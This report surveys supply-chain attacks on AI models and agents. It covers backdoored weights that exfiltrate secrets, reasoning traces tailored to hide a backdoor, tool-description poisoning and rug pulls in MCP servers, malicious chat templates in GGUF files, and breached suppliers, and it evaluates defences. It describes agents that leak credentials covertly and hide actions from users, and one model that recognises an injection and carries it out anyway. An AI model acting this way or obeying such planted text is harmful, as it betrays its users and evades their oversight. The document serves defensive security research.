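*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes "BadSeek", a coding model with 7 billion parameters whose creator altered only the first layer. The security company ProjectDiscovery reported a backdoored model of the same size, trained for under $50, that made a coding agent steal credentials whenever a trigger phrase appeared. AISLE, another security company, reports in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that it planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models with one small fine-tune each. The trigger was a general context made up of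 many small cues, so there was no fixed string to search for.

*Model-as-a-Trojan*, published in October, describes a backdoor that works without the attacker having to deliver a trigger. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), of the software security company JFrog, trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B in about three hours on a single workstation. Whenever the model had a shell tool, which lets an agent run commands on a computer, it began the conversation by reading a secret from its environment and sending it out. It then answered the user's question as usual. Without the tool it behaved normally, so someone who tried it as a chatbot would have found nothing wrong.

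The adapter behaved as intended in all 45 combinations of tool format and test environment, including those where it was meant to fail quietly or stay silent. Without the adapter, the same model did not attempt the theft in any of 24 trials. With it, the model carried out the theft in all 20 trials where the system prompt told it not to run commands unasked. The model sent the secret out in DNS requests, which translate web addresses into numerical ones and which many sandboxes still allow. When the test network answered lookups only for approved domains, the model still tried, but nothing reached the attacker.

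Haryati and Zychlinski tested the adapter only as released, so it is unknown whether the behaviour would survive a deployer's own fine-tuning. They used one model family and one fake secret, and they checked whether the adapter harmed ordinary performance on only 12 tasks.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) used a date as the trigger. They trained an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one had a 2026 date and an extra action that leaked credentials. Haryati and Zychlinski report that the finished agent leaked credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never told the user.

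Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, used a writing style as the trigger. Their attacker publishes a backdoored model, waits for companies to build it into assistants that read incoming mail, and then sends a message in the chosen style. The assistant puts the attacker's link into its summary or draft reply. A biblical style worked at least 97% of the time on every model in one set of tests, even for tasks the attacker had not known about in advance.

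The model also inserted the link into up to 2.5% of ordinary messages. If the insurer's assistant handled 10,000 letters a month, that could mean 250 stray links, and somebody would probably ask about them. Choosing a trigger style involves a similar trade-off. Ordinary letters to an insurer wouldn't use biblical language, but a claims handler might find a letter written that way strange. A legal style would look natural, but it would also appear in honest letters from solicitors.

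*Unreal Thinking* considers a deployer who reads the model's written reasoning before accepting an answer. The attacker presents an adapter as an improvement to the model's reasoning, and trains it in two stages because teaching the bad answers and matching reasoning together tends to be unstable. The adapter first learns to give the bad answer after a trigger while its reasoning stays harmless. Further training replaces that reasoning with text that leads up to the bad answer. A claims handler at the insurer might be suspicious if the reasoning supported review but the answer recommended payment, and less so if both supported payment. Chang and colleagues also tried to suppress the attack by fine-tuning on safety-focused reasoning.

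### Stealing the deployer's training data

The publisher of a base model might want the insurer's claims records more than it wants to influence decisions. Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Privacy Backdoors* that corrupted weights alone can capture individual examples from a customer's fine-tuning data.

The attack uses a basic property of training. Take one neuron that computes *h* = *w*·*x* + *b* from an input *x* and passes the result on only if it is positive. If a single training example activates the neuron, one update changes its weights by −η*gx* and its bias by −η*g*, where *g* is the gradient at the neuron. Anyone who has the weights from before and after can therefore recover the example:

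*x* = (change in *w*) / (change in *b*).

If the weights change by (−0.3, −0.1) and the bias by −0.1, the example was (3, 1). Later updates would normally overwrite this record, so the attacker designs the neuron to shut off after one update. If *h* was 0.5 before this update, it is 0.5 − 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.6 afterwards. The neuron no longer responds to that example, and it receives no updates from examples it does not respond to. With many such neurons, the attacker can collect many examples.

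Reading the traps directly requires both the original weights, which the publisher already has, and the fine-tuned weights, which the insurer might never release. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, avoid the need for the fine-tuned weights by having the code that comes with the model carry out the theft. Their attacker never sees the insurer's data, computers or weights and can only send questions to the finished service.

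While the insurer trains the model, the supplied code searches for data that looks like credentials or personal identifiers and covertly makes the model memorise each item under a label that the attacker can later use to request it. The model returns each secret with a check code, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model made up. In the default setup, which used LoRA, the attack recovered more than 98% of the target secrets exactly. The researchers had planted those secrets in public datasets, and they ran most of their tests on a model with 3 billion parameters.

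Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code supplied with the model. An attack through this code is easier to avoid than a corrupted weight file. The insurer could choose a model that runs on a standard library's own code, or strip identifiers from the claims before training. Reading the supplied code might also help, though the researchers report that their version of the attack got past code audits.

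### How closely the experiments resemble practice

Most of these models are small. The agents that Zhan and colleagues trained had 3 to 30 billion parameters, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* used a model with 8 billion. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but the success rates of 8%, 20% and 7% in the coding experiment show no trend with size. Commercial developers start from much larger models and train them for longer. Zhan and colleagues cite Cursor's coding model Composer 2, which started from the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and went through further pretraining, a short stage of fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. Their own reinforcement learning ran for 150 steps. In one experiment, continuing the clean fine-tuning on the same data did not eliminate the backdoor, but it is still unclear whether longer or more varied training would.

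*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that cheap fine-tunes with a fixed trigger phrase are unrealistic and that nobody would use the resulting models in production. The coding experiment partly supports this. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks, while the backdoored version solved 20, and even fewer after the developer's training. A developer who compared the backdoored model with the one it was supposedly based on would reject it. Cheap attacks don't always do this much damage, but the tests for damage have often been small.

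The attacker's access also differs between experiments. Anyone can upload an adapter, but it harms only people who choose a stranger's adapter. Putting the same behaviour into a major developer's release would reach far more deployers, but would require control of that developer's training or download page. The attacker would also have to make the hidden behaviour survive each customer's changes without knowing what they will be. Zhan and colleagues' attacker knew the customer's type of work and agent software in advance, so their 74% is probably closer to the result for a targeted attack than for a model released to everyone.

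## Experiments with hostile tool servers, plugins and agent skills

The operator of a hostile tool server can describe the behaviour they want in plain English and rewrite it at any time, whereas the publisher of a hostile base model has to hide the behaviour in the weights and hope that it survives whatever the customer does next. Since April 2025 researchers have tested how often agents obey such text. The reported rates range from almost never to almost always, depending on the model and on what the researchers counted as obeying.

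### What the agent receives

When the insurer connects its policy-search server, the agent requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server sends a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters, which can have their own descriptions. The model reads all of this before it receives the first claim. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) note in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that MCP doesn't limit a description's length or content. They read the code of eleven popular frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) and found that all of them pass descriptions to the model unchecked.

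Each tool also has code behind it. On a local server, the code runs on the insurer's machine with the permissions of whoever started it. On a remote server, it runs on the operator's machine and receives whatever the agent sends. Plugins and agent skills also combine text with code, but a skill's text consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

An agent can also encounter hostile text on a web page, but only if it visits the page, and the text normally disappears when the conversation ends. Somebody at the insurer, however, chose the tool server and added it to a configuration file. *MCP-DPT* (2026) notes that agent applications often relaunch every registered server at startup without asking the user again, which puts the server's descriptions in every conversation, even if the agent never uses its tools.

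Developers of agent software tend to treat whatever a user installs as trusted. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported a problem with changing tool definitions in Microsoft's AutoGen framework, the company replied that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted. This answer is reasonable for a local server, because a malicious program on the insurer's machine can read the files without persuading the model. It is weaker for a remote server, whose operator can reach the insurer's files only through the agent.

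### Descriptions that redirect an agent

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gave the first well-known demonstration. The company, which develops security tools for agents, built a tool that added two numbers and connected it to the coding agent Cursor. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read a file of credentials and the user's private login key, send them in a spare parameter, and not mention it. Cursor asked the user for confirmation and then complied, but the dialog did not show the full contents of what it was about to send.

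A second experiment connected an agent to a trusted mail server and a hostile server. The hostile tool again only added numbers, but its description included an instruction that all mail had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent then used the trusted server to send the user's mail to that address, even when the user had named someone else. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*. The operator of the insurer's policy search could redirect claims letters in the same way without access to the mail server.

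In a *rug pull*, the server's operator replaces a harmless tool description after the user has approved it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP has no built-in way to pin a description to a version, so a server that passed an audit may behave differently afterwards. A real mail server, postmark-mcp, turned malicious after people had installed it. If the new description shadows another server's tools, the attack can work without the hostile server ever appearing in the log the user sees.

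### How often the attacks work

Invariant Labs showed that the attacks were possible but gave no success rates. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test, *MCPTox*, using 45 real servers with 353 tools. In each of 1,348 cases, they added a poisoned tool to a server's list and gave the agent an innocent request. An attack counted as successful only if the agent requested a harmful action from one of the server's genuine tools. They chose this rule because a permission system might block an unfamiliar tool but let a familiar one through.

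The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings. Changing a detail of a user-requested action, such as the recipient of a message, worked best, at 46.7%. Models rarely detected the attack, and every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the planted instruction. In 18.9% of the failures, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. This did not count as a success, but in practice it would run the attacker's code.

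Wang and colleagues also took hostile instructions that an older test had placed in tool results and put them in tool descriptions. One model obeyed 0.1% of these, compared with 41.8% of the instructions written for descriptions. The researchers suggest that a result gets the model's attention because it is the newest item in the conversation, while a description is one of many. An attacker who operates an installed tool therefore has a lasting presence but has to word instructions more carefully than one who puts them in a web page.

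Three benchmarks from 2026 checked more than the model's requests. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran 32 attacks in a sandbox and then looked for actual damage. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent software fixed and changed only the model. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tried 45 attacks on combinations of 18 models and 12 software setups, with a planted secret and a decoy website to receive it.

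| Benchmark | Servers and tools | Models | What counts as success | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (MCPTox) | 45 real servers, 353 tools | 20 settings | The model requests the harmful action | 36.5% | 5.1%, 72.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 32 poisoned tools alongside ordinary servers | 8 | Damage in the sandbox | About 88% | 72.3%, 99.7% |
| Birhan and colleagues | 16 servers, 75 tools | 9 | Any of 25 kinds of attack reaches its goal | 64.4% | 44.3%, 81.6% |
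| Shaikh and Montaruli | One genuine server with five tools, one hostile server | 18 | The agent makes a harmful call, or the decoy receives a request | 22.9% | 0.4%, 49.7% |

These averages are not comparable. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox, 90.0% in the test by Liu and colleagues, and 3.6% in the one by Shaikh and Montaruli. The last figure may not mean that the model resisted the attacks, because Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure whether the models could finish the tasks without poisoning. A model that struggled to use the tools would look safe. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 12.4% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's test and 67.5% in COPEX, but COPEX includes attacks that the model cannot see, such as exploiting a flaw in the client software, which worked every time on every model.

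Of the 2,113 successes that Shaikh and Montaruli recorded, only 255 delivered the secret to the decoy, or 2.8% of all completed runs. That figure understates the danger because in another 1,067 successes the agent called a tool on the hostile server that only simulated sending the request, and a real attacker would have made the tool work.

An average also doesn't reflect the attacker's ability to choose the attack. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran the full test twice, 93.5% of the combinations of attack and model had the same result both times, so success depends much more on the combination than on chance. An operator who knew the insurer's model could try many descriptions on a private copy of the setup and publish one that worked. Most victims would not notice, since the agents that Liu and colleagues tested still completed more than 90% of the users' own requests.

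These tests were also short. Shaikh and Montaruli used a single user request each time. Chu surveyed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that develop over several sessions, which the operator of an installed tool is well placed to carry out.

### Whether more capable models do better

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3, a family of models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on and off. Switching it on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at all four sizes. Size had a less consistent effect. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one. Liu and colleagues report that attacks on a weaker model sometimes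 failed only because the model could not follow their several steps.

The newer results don't support a general rule about how a model's ability affects its resistance. In the test by Shaikh and Montaruli, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 all stayed below 2%, while the older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were at 12.5% and 14.5%. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Large 2 to 43.7% for Large 3. In COPEX, two small models with about 3 billion parameters ranked between the most and least resistant large models. How a developer trains its models to treat tool text probably matters more than their general ability.

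Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description, so its low failure rate seems to come from recognizing the attack. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection but carried it out anyway. Shaikh and Montaruli also warn that their attacks came from published work, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. A new attack might succeed more often.

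The framework mattered much less on average. Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites another study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation. But the framework could matter a great deal for a single model. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 points across those nine setups, so the insurer would need to test its own combination of model and framework.

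### Defences and their costs

The table gives what these studies measured. A dash means that they did not measure it.

| Defence | Main target | Effect on safety | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning descriptions for suspicious wording | Hostile descriptions | Caught 20 of 45 attacks | Flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions |
| A guard model that reads descriptions and results | Hostile descriptions and results | Cut average success from 80.6% to 53.8% on eight attacks | – |
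| Rejecting duplicate tool names | Interference between servers | 16.6% success, against 23.4–26.1% in nine other setups | – |
| Pinned or signed descriptions | Change after approval | – | – |
| Narrow permissions | All of them | – | – |
| Tracking data between servers | Leaks from one server to another | Less leakage in a pilot with one model | Task success no lower |

Ten days after its demonstration, Invariant Labs released a description scanner, MCP-Scan. The scanner in the table is a simpler one that Shaikh and Montaruli wrote. It missed attacks that were worded as company policy, written in another language or delivered in a tool's results. Descriptions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded 66.0% of the time. The false alarms are a minor problem, because a person could read nine flagged descriptions in a few minutes. This kind of scanner would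 be nearly useless for agent skills, since legitimate skills also give the agent instructions. None of the benchmarks above tests skills.

A guard model can judge meaning as well as wording, but its results in COPEX were uneven. Birhan and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of attacks in which a server changes its list of tools from 85% to 15%. It did nothing against servers that imitate a trusted server's name, perhaps because an impostor's description can be entirely ordinary. Adding a second guard to check the user's own request lowered the overall average success rate to 41.2%. But the researchers counted every blocked request as a prevented attack, so a guard that blocked all requests would have scored perfectly. The defence tests also ran each scenario only once per model.

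Liu and colleagues tested a filter built on LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, with two models. It reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4% but raised it on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98.0% to 99.8%. They describe such filters as potentially counterproductive, but the increase on Gemini is about three runs out of 160, which could easily be chance.

Pinning is the natural defence against changes made after approval. The client stores a hash of each description and parameter list when the user approves the server, compares it on every later connection, and stops if anything differs. In COPEX, which had no pinning, attacks in which a tool changed its behaviour after gaining trust succeeded 56.3% of the time on average, ranging from 0% on the two Claude models to 93.3% on a small Llama model. Pinning would not stop all of these, because a remote operator can change the code or the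 results without changing the description. Pinning also requires someone to approve every legitimate update, and people who approve many updates may stop reading them.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported rug pulls to the maintainers of the MCP software kit, who replied that the host application should protect against them by reviewing each tool call. That works only if the reviewer can see the whole call, and Cursor's users could not in 2025. Shaikh and Montaruli also recommend cryptographic signatures on tool definitions, and *AEGIS* (2026) lists two published designs. Like signatures on models, these signatures would reveal tampering but not whether the signer is dishonest.

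Narrowing tools' permissions does not require judging whether the text is malicious. The MCPTox attacks use genuine tools, so restricting the hostile tool achieves little. The insurer should restrict the genuine tools an attacker would want to use, for instance by letting its mail tool write only to the policyholder named in the claim. AG2, the framework with the lowest rate (4.6%), hints at what such limits might achieve, because its software rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Nobody checked whether it also failed to complete legitimate ones. Many operators set much looser permissions. *Exposed by Design* (2026) counted 687 tools on internet-facing servers that let callers run system commands with no access controls.

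Rejecting duplicate tool names is a crude way to isolate servers from one another. It blocked all 14 attacks in which the hostile server reused a genuine tool's name, but it could also reject two honest servers that both call a tool "search". It does not block a tool description that refers to another server's tool, as in Invariant Labs' mail experiment.

*MCPHunt* (2026) comes closer to measuring isolation, although it studies accidental data transfers between servers, with no attacker. Specific instructions in the prompt reduced forbidden transfers to as little as 0.3%, while general reminders did little. A guard that tracked the data outside the model also reduced leakage, without lowering task success in the one model tested. A hostile server would try to make the agent ignore any instruction in its prompt, so the tracking guard is the more promising defense.

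Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, warns against giving one agent private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. The insurer's assistant has all three because its job is to read policies, receive text from outsiders and write letters. The insurer could split it into two agents, one that can search policies and one that can send mail, but the second still needs some policy details to write a useful letter. The first agent could pass those details on in a fixed form with fields for the claim number, decision and amount, which would leave little room for hidden instructions. The letters would be less personal, and the form would not stop a hostile policy server from giving the first agent false information about a garage's claim.

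## Scans of public model hubs and tool registries

Researchers built nearly all the hostile models and tools described so far. Security companies look for what criminals have published by scanning the hubs and registries that deployers download from. The largest of these scans covered all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones. (A repository is the folder in which an account publishes a model.) The low count is somewhat reassuring about malware but much less so about backdoors, because the scan looked for hostile code and text.

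### Early scans

In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported roughly 100 uploads to Hugging Face that took hidden actions when a user loaded them. Hugging Face's own checks had missed them. HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) reports that most looked like harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face* reports that JFrog judged ten to be truly malicious. One model opened a *reverse shell*, a connection through which an outsider can run commands on the user's computer. The malicious files used pickle, a weight format that can run code while loading.

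Protect AI, which scans models in partnership with Hugging Face, reported much larger numbers in 2025. According to The Next Web (2026), it found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, out of more than four million examined. That would be 1.3% of models, but the hub had only 3.27 million public repositories even in late 2026, so Protect AI was probably counting several versions of the same model. Suspicious files are also not always malicious. Only about a tenth of the uploads that JFrog flagged turned out to be, and nobody has published a similar breakdown of the 51,700 models.

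Even someone who reads the code can struggle to classify it. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that opened reverse shells and had apparently been available for more than eight months. Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs, who found them, thought they looked like tests of a new attack method. JFrog's researchers pointed out that security researchers usually make their demonstrations harmless, and these models were not harmless.

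The hub's scanner had missed both models because the files were damaged and packed in an unusual way. Hugging Face has since improved the scanner's handling of damaged files. ReversingLabs considers the scanner's reliance on a blocklist of dangerous functions a more basic weakness, since other researchers had already found dangerous functions missing from it.

### Five models from two accounts

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan by a security researcher who publishes as Düzgün on the site Malspark. It lists five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by 27 November. All five were in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, and came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

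The Mir2k attack took several days:

1. The account uploaded two "uncensored" models with a Windows program added to the end of each file, after the weights. The chat templates were still clean.
2. On 26 November it replaced both templates. The new ones added a hidden message instructing the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language.
3. A user who copied that line and ran it extracted the program from the model file, which was already on the computer, and started it.

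The program could sit there unnoticed because a GGUF file begins with a list of where each block of weights starts and ends. The software that runs the model reads only those blocks and ignores anything after them, so the model loads and answers normally. The loader for Safetensors, another common format, rejects files that contain more data than they declare.

Neither change works without the other, because the program cannot start itself and the template contains only text. The template makes the model reply with a command that starts the program, and someone who has just asked a local model for help may well trust that command. Once running, the program gave the attacker remote control of the computer, looked for saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and mined cryptocurrency when the machine was idle. Düzgün found no earlier public report of this combination, although researchers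 had demonstrated both parts separately.

The timdedid models contained no program. When a user's message included the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction telling any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The trigger is so common that it does little to conceal the attack. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) relays more of the findings, including download counts for each account.

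| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | 2 | 3 identical copies |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| Hidden program in the file | Yes | No |
| When the template adds its message | Every conversation | When the user's message contains "What is" |
| What has to happen next | The user runs the command | An agent obeys and has permission to run commands |
| Result | Remote control and theft | Unknown, because nobody recovered the script |

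"Victims" in the report's title is too strong. According to the report itself, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and nobody knows how many users ran the command. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the program but not the template that prompts users to start it.

Five poisoned repositories in 3.27 million is one in about 655,000, but most repositories have no chat template to poison. ThreatRoundup reports that the scan parsed 572,184 templates, which makes the rate one in about 114,000. For someone choosing a GGUF model, a better comparison is with the roughly 180,000 repositories that held GGUF files in April 2026, which would make the rate one in about 36,000. The risk is probably higher still for models advertised as "uncensored", as all five were.

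Mir2k changed its templates on the day of the scan, so searching only templates a day earlier would have found just the timdedid models. Checking for extra data after the weights would have caught Mir2k sooner.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A copy of a timdedid model, which KIberblick confirmed by its hash was the same file, was still available that day from Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick also notes that Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to the site's documentation. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per parameter, so the scan would skip most models of a useful size.

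### Instructions in the chat template

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) had demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates more than a year earlier. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, told Hugging Face and the developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, about the problem in June 2025. TechIntelPro reports that neither classed it as a direct vulnerability and both left users to vet their own models.

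Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, then measured how well such attacks work. Let *T(m)* be the text that an honest template produces from a conversation *m*, *τ* the trigger phrase and *π* the attacker's instruction. The altered template *T′* produces

*T′(m)* = *π* followed by *T(m)*, if the user's latest message contains *τ*;
*T′(m)* = *T(m)*, otherwise.

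Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the clean template, so no test of its answers could reveal a difference. With the trigger, the template puts the attacker's instruction before anything the deployer has written. In the insurer's case, the fraudster could set *τ* to the garage's name and *π* to an instruction to recommend payment, without training anything.

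The researchers tested this on 18 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one test, the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers whenever a question included "please answer precisely". Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. The trigger phrase or the altered template alone made almost no difference. In another test, models inserted the attacker's link in about 90% of triggered answers when the link was visible and 81% when it was hidden in a comment. Results were similar across four programs for running models.

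They also served altered models to unmodified agents. A shopping agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker as soon as a checkout form appeared, in all four trials, and then completed the purchase normally. A coding agent added the attacker's script to a web application after the developer asked it to "make it production ready", and did not mention the addition in its summary.

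These demonstrations were small, and results on larger agent benchmarks were more mixed. In AgentDojo, which tests whether injected instructions can divert an agent from its task, the attack succeeded 68.9% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often ignored the instruction because its reasoning stayed on the user's task, or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Most defences against prompt injection had little effect because they screen what the agent reads, and the template adds its text elsewhere. One defence cut the attack's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2% in a second benchmark, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

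*BadTemplate* (2026) uses the same route to attack models that classify text. The insurer's assistant classifies text when it chooses between payment and review.

The altered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. A person reading them might have noticed the backdoor, because it is a few lines of ordinary text and logic in the template. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in the hub's GGUF files. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 13 working weeks. The insurer would have to read only one. It could also ignore the downloaded template and supply one it had checked.

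### Imitated and abandoned names

In May 2026 a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter became one of the most popular on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository copied the real model's description almost word for word and included instructions to run a script, which installed a program that stole passwords.

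The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer considered those figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Users often treat high download counts as a sign of safety. The page's count was about a hundred times the total for Düzgün's five models, but this comparison is weak evidence of how many people either attack reached. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers linked six more repositories to a similar script.

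Attackers can also claim a name before its owner does. Besides its two malicious models, Mir2k had created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a far larger use of fake pages, which JFrog reported in November 2026.

In 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that someone else can take over a model's genuine address. An address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account, anyone who registers the same account name can publish a different model at the old address. If the insurer's installation script fetches the claims model by address each time it sets up a new server, it would then fetch the new model without reporting an error, although nobody at the insurer had mistyped anything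 or chosen a new supplier. Hive Security, a security blog, lists this "namespace hijacking" among five ways to attack users of model hubs.

Content scans are poorly suited to detecting attacks in which an account's new owner replaces its model. The replacement could be an ordinary, working model with a backdoor in its weights, and the only clue would be that the account had changed hands.

### Tool servers and agent skills

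Attackers have also published malicious agent skills on ClawHub, a public skill registry. According to The Next Web, the attacks on ClawHub and Hugging Face use different techniques, but both exploit developers' trust in a shared repository.

Scanning tool descriptions for suspicious wording could give misleading totals on a large registry. If a registry had 10,000 tools, ten of them hostile, a scanner with the detection and false-alarm rates that Shaikh and Montaruli measured for theirs would catch about four of the hostile tools and flag about 720 honest ones. A report of the scan could then count more than 700 suspicious tools, of which fewer than 1% were malicious. Checking all of them at five minutes each would take about 60 hours, which is feasible, but about six hostile tools would remain in the registry.

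*Exposed by Design* counted tools that lacked access controls. That is careless, but it doesn't mean the operators are hostile. Adding these tools to a count of malicious ones would mix two different problems. A remote server can also respond differently to a scanner than to an agent.

### How far one bad base model could spread

Uploaders on Hugging Face can state which model theirs came from. Combining these statements into a family tree helps estimate how many models would inherit a fault in one of them. Most deployers download derived models rather than the originals. According to Fogel and colleagues, the original developers typically release full-precision weights, and GGUF files, mostly made by other people, account for about 89.5% of the quantized models on the hub.

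Suppose that a base model has 500 fine-tuned descendants and that each of these has four quantized copies. One publisher's decision could then affect 2,500 other repositories, but different faults would spread through them differently:

- A backdoor in the weights would reach all of them, though fine-tuning might weaken it, as it did in the coding-agent experiment by Zhan and colleagues.
- A poisoned chat template would spread wherever people copied it along with the model. The 3,130 templates cover about 180,000 repositories, an average of 57 each, so copying is common.
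- A program added after the weights, as in the Mir2k files, should disappear when somebody makes a new quantized copy, because the conversion reads only the weights and the declared information.

The family tree can be wrong because an uploader can name a respected parent that the model doesn't have or leave out the real one. Tests of whether one model descends from another can check only individual claims. The tree also omits products that never appear on the hub, such as Cursor's Composer 2, which reaches its users through Cursor's own software.

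### Why a low count says little about weights

If the publisher of that base model had trained it to approve one garage's claims, a scan like Düzgün's would flag none of the 2,501 repositories. The count of five therefore does not show whether Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with backdoored weights or none.

A scan can also miss malware hidden in a model's weights. Düzgün cites *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant digits of a model's parameters, where small changes barely affect the model's answers. Something outside the weights still has to extract and start the malware, which gives a scanner another chance to catch the attack. The deployer's normal use of the model is enough to run a behavioural backdoor, without a separate step to extract or start it.

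Criminals may also have had little reason to put backdoors in weights. A password stealer can make money from almost anyone who runs it, but a model that favours one garage is useful only if an insurer picks that model and lets it decide claims. The low count of malware is no evidence about attackers who target a particular deployer, because they would have good reason to avoid methods that a scanner can detect.

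## Case reports: suppliers that were breached or turned malicious

Scanners mostly catch uploads from strangers whom a careful deployer would never have chosen, but incident reports also cover suppliers that people had good reason to trust. In most of the cases made public since July 2025, an attacker broke into an honest supplier and used it to deliver malicious software. None of these cases involved hidden behaviour in a model's weights.

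### A mail tool that copied every message

The postmark-mcp package is the closest real counterpart to the insurer's mail server. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, publishes a tool server that lets AI assistants send mail. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer put a package with the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. Koi Security, which discovered the problem, found that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email.

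Koi describes a tool that developers relied on and were recommending to their teams. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the first release to 15 September, two days before the malicious release. If that date is right, few people had time to come to rely on the tool. The 15 clean versions would still have satisfied an insurer that reviewed the tool once, before installing it.

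ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports more than 1,643 downloads. Koi estimated from weekly downloads that 3,000 to 15,000 emails may have leaked, but Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that the real number is unknown and could be smaller. Koi's automated risk checks flagged the package within two weeks of the change. The developer deleted it from npm after Koi got in touch, but that did not protect people who had already installed it. Koi could only guess at the developer's motive.

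The defences tested against hostile tool descriptions would not have helped, because the extra line was in the server's code. The agent did what the user asked and never saw the second recipient. A rule in the agent software that let the insurer's letters go only to the policyholder would also have failed, because the server added the address after the agent had passed it the letter.

### A coding assistant with instructions to delete everything

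Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. In July 2025 an attacker obtained an access token and added code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), says its release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July, the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July, after outside researchers raised the alarm.

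JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code started Amazon's own command-line assistant and prompted it to wipe the user's machine and delete their cloud resources. The attacker didn't need to ship a program that deletes files, because the user already had an agent with permission to do it.

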